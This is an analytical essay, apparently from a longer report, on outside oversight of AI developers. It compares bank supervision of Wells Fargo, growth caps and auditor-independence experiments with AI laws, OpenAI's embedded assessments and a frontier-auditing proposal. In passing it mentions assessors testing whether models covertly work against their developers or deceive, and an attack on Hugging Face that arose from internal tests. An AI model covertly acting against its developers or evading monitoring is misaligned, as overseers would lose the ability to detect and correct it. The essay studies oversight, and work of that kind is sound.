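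The audit of internal controls is another possible benefit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires the managers of a listed American company to assess its controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor must examine them too. Newly listed companies get time to prepare, so Anthropic does not have to meet these requirements until its second annual report, due in early 2028.

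These audits check whether a company's financial statements are reliable, not whether its products are safe. Wells Fargo was subject to the same law throughout the years when its employees were opening false customer accounts. The fees from those accounts were far too small to distort the bank's financial statements, so an auditor could approve its financial controls without noticing the fraud. A financial audit of an AI developer could similarly miss a safety team that lacked the authority to stop a launch.

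Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the requirement for a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, The Standard reported. The prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

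Selling shares may also affect how openly a company discusses danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the risks of advanced AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A prospectus is a legal and sales document, so it may not reflect what Anthropic's staff say to one another. But if investors buy shares expecting a normal company, its leaders may find it harder to explain a long pause.

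## Does outside oversight prevent the erosion?

Large banks have for decades had the auditors and analysts that a share listing brings, along with government examiners who look for weak controls. Wells Fargo had all of them while its employees were opening false accounts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assigned the bank a team of examiners with a legal right to see its records and the power to require changes. The examiners asked about sales complaints in January 2010, more than three years before the Los Angeles Times exposed the practice, but did not assess how the bank managed its sales practices until 2015.

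Two official reviews describe what went wrong in the OCC's supervision of Wells Fargo. *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) is the OCC's internal study, and *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020) is an audit by the Treasury inspector general, who oversees the agency.

### What the examiners knew

In December 2009, an examiner read a report listing 521 complaints about sales violations that Wells Fargo's ethics line had received that year. At a meeting the next month, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt about some 700 whistleblower cases of staff gaming their bonus plans. She said the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. She added that it limited branch bonuses to 10% to 20% of cash pay.

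The OCC found no evidence that the examiners then asked the bank for an analysis or looked for the cause themselves. Yet they already suspected one. In September 2010 they attributed the complaints to cross-selling incentives and wrote that they knew of "no assessment of the risks and controls" attached to the goal of selling each household eight products. Over the next few years, they repeatedly planned to look more closely and then did less:

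| Year | What the examiners planned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A 66-day review of pay below executive level | A 20-day review of how the bank's auditors covered pay, with no conclusion about pay itself |
| 2013 | Tests of complaints and a review of sales incentives in the Community Bank | A high-level review without testing any complaints, partly because they were short of staff |
| 2015 | A review of operational risk, in a year when sales conduct was a main priority | A meeting with managers about complaints, after which they rated oversight of complaints satisfactory |

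After the 2013 review, the OCC told the bank in a letter that it had found nothing in the incentive programme that would encourage aggressive selling. It sent the letter in January 2014, a few weeks after the second Los Angeles Times article.

The OCC also lost track of a problem it had identified. In March 2010 it required the bank to set up a company-wide system for handling complaints. The OCC postponed its follow-up, then closed the finding in October 2013, before the bank had fully fixed the problem. It moved the remaining work into a broader finding about risk management. The bank still had not finished that work when the OCC made it part of the 2016 order.

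Examiners told Treasury OIG that they had competing priorities and limited resources, and that the bank's good reputation made them trust its explanations. The OCC added that the examiners had focused on the bank's processes and paid too little attention to the information those processes produced. Wells Fargo's internal auditors had made the same mistake when they rated the bank's detection process "Effective". The examiners' jobs did not depend on Tolstedt, so independence alone did not prevent the error.

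Managers also misled the examiners. In its 2020 settlement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that Community Bank leaders had impeded examinations in February and May 2015 by playing down the sales pressure and the size of the problem. That does not explain why examiners had tested so little in the previous five years.

The inspector general believes that the OCC could have acted sooner if it had assessed sales practices before 2015. That judgment is made in hindsight, and the examiners had many other risks to consider. But gaming was the most common subject of ethics-line referrals in three successive OCC assessments, from 2010 to 2012, so the warning was already prominent at the time.

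### A limit on growth

The OCC's share of the 2016 penalties was $35 million. Thomas Curry, who then headed the agency, told a Senate committee that Wells Fargo had engaged in "reckless unsafe or unsound banking practices" (Curry, 2016). The bank had made a profit of about $22.9 billion the year before, so the OCC's fine equalled about 13 hours of profit. The OCC also ordered the bank to compensate customers and repair its controls.

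The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, imposed a different penalty in February 2018. It barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it sufficiently improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

A growth cap costs a bank more each year until the bank satisfies its supervisor, while a fine is a fixed amount. Suppose a bank with $2 trillion in assets earns 1% on them and would normally grow by 5% a year. A cap would cost it $1 billion in the first year, $2.05 billion in the second and about $8.1 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $31 billion over the seven years. By comparison, Wells Fargo's largest settlement over the false accounts was $3 billion.

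A cap also changes the position of control staff. A manager who wants to expand usually has a reason to resist spending on compliance, but under a cap the bank cannot expand until the compliance work is finished. When the Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's cap, the bank gave each full-time employee a $2,000 award, so even employees with no role in compliance benefited from that work.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement the cap caused, because the bank also replaced its chief executive and was working under several other regulatory orders. The cap came too late to prevent the false accounts, and it limited the bank's total size without distinguishing between safe and dangerous business.

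In October 2024 the OCC imposed a similar limit on TD Bank, capping the combined assets of its two American banks at their 30 September level of about $434 billion. If TD misses the deadlines for repairing its controls, the OCC can make the banks shrink by up to 7%. The cap covers only the American banks, so TD's parent company can still grow in Canada. Even so, it directly counters the incentive to keep TD's budget flat, because saving money on compliance can now limit the bank's growth.

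An equivalent penalty for an AI developer would bar it from training a more powerful model until it had repaired its monitoring. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned training run, but it decided for itself when to resume.

### Inspections chosen at random

The Wells Fargo case shows that supervision can fail, but not how often it works, because a scandal that examiners prevent leaves little evidence. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected companies would also be misleading, because inspectors often visit a workplace in response to an injury. Inspected workplaces can therefore look more dangerous even if the visits make them safer.

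California's workplace safety agency avoids this problem in some of its inspections by choosing workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, which is about five fewer injuries in a factory that would otherwise have had 50. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no evidence that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to close, though a study of this size could have missed a small loss of jobs.

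The employer did not choose or pay these inspectors, and they could enter the workplace, fine the employer and order it to fix hazards. The threat of a return visit may have mattered as much as any advice they gave.

The study counted injuries, which happen often enough to measure, so it is weaker evidence about rare disasters. An inspector can see an unguarded saw, and the employer can guard it that week. Nobody has a comparable count of how often inspections prevent a nuclear accident or a dangerous AI model. The coal managers in Gilje and Wittry's research mainly took extra risks that involved unlikely accidents.

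### Auditors who need their clients

Governments often rely on private auditors because they have too few inspectors of their own. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant traditionally hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

An auditor paid by the plant he inspects has a reason to please it. Suppose he charges $1,000 a year and expects to keep a client for ten years. Reporting that the plant breaks the law could cost him $10,000 in future fees, and other plants may hear that he is strict. He loses nothing by reporting a false reading just below the legal limit, unless someone measures again.

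Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other group, the arrangement worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
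2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the engineers'.

Under the traditional arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A regulator who trusted the audits would therefore have missed at least 52 violators per 100 plants.

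Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, made the largest cuts. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution partly because the regulator read them and had the legal power to act on them.

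The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the better pay or the repeat measurements. It also concerned a quantity that two people can measure with the same instrument. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive, which makes it harder to tell a dishonest report from a mistaken one.

### What gives an outside checker power

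The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the checker. An assigned auditor did not need to worry about losing the client. Boeing's certifying employees were in a worse position than Gujarat's traditional auditors, because they worked for the company they checked. The OCC is a mixed case, because banks fund it through compulsory fees but cannot choose their examiners. A bank that dislikes the OCC can still apply to become a state bank with different supervisors.

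Outside overseers also need to see what the organisation is actually doing. Wells Fargo's managers could mislead examiners who had broad legal access, and an evaluator who sees only documents the company has selected is easier to mislead. OpenAI, for example, asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to examine only one week of events.

Outside checkers, like internal control staff, need the authority to stop an activity. The growth caps prevented Wells Fargo and TD from simply paying a penalty and continuing to expand.

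Publishing findings can partly replace that power, since customers, investors and lawmakers can act on them. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, so nobody outside could ask in 2010 why the OCC had found no risk assessment of Wells Fargo's sales goals. Confidentiality is useful because news of a weakness might start a run on a bank, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when examiners postpone their work.

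The examiners who supervised Wells Fargo had independence, access and the power to require changes, but for years they did not use them to investigate the cause of the complaints. These powers make effective oversight possible, but overseers also need enough staff and a habit of checking what managers tell them.

### The rules for AI developers in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. The law requires them to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and to protect employees who raise certain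 concerns.

The duty to explain changes gives researchers a dated reason for every major revision, which makes Barkett and colleagues' test for distinguishing learning from drift easier to apply. But the developer still writes the framework, and it can weaken a rule if it announces and explains the change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar rules on frameworks but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit of whether a developer follows its own framework.

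The EU AI Act gives officials more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and in serious cases restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it.

At the federal level, the United States relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies can ignore without breaking the law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

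The last row of the table covers OpenAI's embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Can it stop a model? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | No | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
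| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | Incident reports and frameworks | No | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer hires an independent auditor | Evidence of whether the developer follows its framework | No | Safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can appoint experts | Documents and the model itself | Yes, in the European market | Some summaries of safety documents |
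| White House accord | The company arranges an external auditor | Safety controls, on terms that no law sets | No | No legal duty to publish |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI; Transluce and METR take no payment | Agreed models, records and staff | No | Assessors' reports, after possible redactions |

None of these arrangements assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. Illinois's audit is closest to Gujarat's traditional arrangement, in which the company chose its own auditor. An auditor's concern for their reputation may provide some protection, but Gujarat's auditors also had reputations to lose.

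The penalties in the state laws are also small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $1.3 billion for Anthropic at the same rate of revenue. Developers also face legal risk under general laws not written for AI, which California used to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

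The Commission's power over the European market is the closest equivalent to a bank supervisor's power to restrict business. The Commission could make a release less profitable, but it cannot directly stop an American company from training a model or using it internally in the United States, and the attack on Hugging Face came from internal tests.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

Developers already let outsiders test some models before release. OpenAI says it has supported such testing since GPT-4, and that outside teams use their own methods to assess particular capabilities. But when METR (2026) evaluated the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. Companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

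In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said they would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to test and the principles it wanted them to follow. These included time for developers to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit, but it also helps a company that wants to avoid bad news during a launch.

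OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
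| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment to follow in 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices, see models' unedited reasoning and read selected internal tests. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

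In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will give a complete version of its findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes to the committee directly. This could reduce structural secrecy, because the committee, which can stop a release, will hear from people who do not report to OpenAI's managers.

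Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits in public, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms that TheZvi quotes, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the assessors can say so.

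Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that her manager shortened a test to meet a launch date. The assessor can look for emails or logs that show the change, but may not have access to them. If OpenAI will not confirm the story, the public report could mention the refusal without describing the allegation. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was serious.

### How far the access falls short

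Critics mainly object that this is not the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She also said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

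Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, which confirms part of the objection. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI's and Transluce's published terms support the magazine's main criticism.

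TheZvi reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made the same objection. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week and asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all. Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI, so his account is not neutral, but it is consistent with the agreements that followed.

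OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Some of the limits are reasonable. Slack contains personal messages, customers' information and trade secrets, and every extra person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk. A six-week pilot is a sensible way to find out what assessors need. These reasons support a gradual start, but Altman's promise did not describe one. The assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 will be a fair test of OpenAI's reply, because OpenAI has said the assessment will include broader access and information on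 how test results affect releases.

Payment seems a smaller problem here than it was in Gujarat. Transluce will take no money from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and free use of their models. But an unpaid assessor still depends on the company for access. If OpenAI does not invite it back because of a harsh report, the assessor loses the access it needs to do its work, much as an auditor in Gujarat could lose a client.

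Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. According to a report by The Information that TheZvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. TheZvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks like contract work for OpenAI. The arrangement may still make models safer, since Goodfire's findings go to the people who train the models, but it resembles the second line's expert support more than an independent audit.

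The choice of research topics is a more serious limit than the lack of access to Slack. The four organisations will study how models behave and how well OpenAI can detect misbehaviour. TheZvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The published terms also don't include looking for commercial pressure, for example in launch schedules or budgets.

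Sources also disagree about why OpenAI admitted the assessors. ITPro attributes the decision to political pressure because OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. TheZvi welcomes the decision as voluntary. The accord has no legal force, so OpenAI could end or narrow the programme without breaking a law, although it would have to answer for going back on a very public promise.

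### A proposal to audit the whole company

In January 2026, ten months before OpenAI's programme began, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader arrangement. Outside experts would use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, the law and the best standards in the industry. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

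The auditors would examine the whole company, including its models, its training methods, its governance records and how it divides its computing power, and they could interview staff. This would let them check a complaint like Jan Leike's about his team's share of OpenAI's computing power. They would repeat their reviews after major releases and serious incidents, because a conclusion about one version of a system may be out of date within days.

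The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and a wider look at the company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
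- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

OpenAI's embedded assessments seem to fall between the first two levels. The assessors see more internal information than most earlier evaluators did, but the agreed subjects are too narrow for them to judge the whole company. Even a full Level 2 audit could not rule out the kind of deception that Wells Fargo's managers used on the OCC.

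Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, to protect their independence. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Brundage and colleagues would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, whereas OpenAI has agreed different terms with each assessor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A common fund like Gujarat's would be one option.

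Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out such audits and so stand to gain from demand for them. These contributors also know better than most what information developers withhold. According to the paper, contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

Finding enough qualified auditors is the harder practical problem. Few experts understand both frontier models and corporate governance, and many of them work for the developers or used to. Requiring every company to have an audit by next year could produce quick, superficial reports from auditors who cannot challenge what they are told. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want accreditation for auditors and public assessments of their work.

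They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Treasury's inspector general did similar work when it examined the OCC's supervision of Wells Fargo, but published its audit ten years after OCC examiners first asked Tolstedt about the complaints. An oversight body for AI auditors would have to work much faster, since a developer can release several generations of models in that time.
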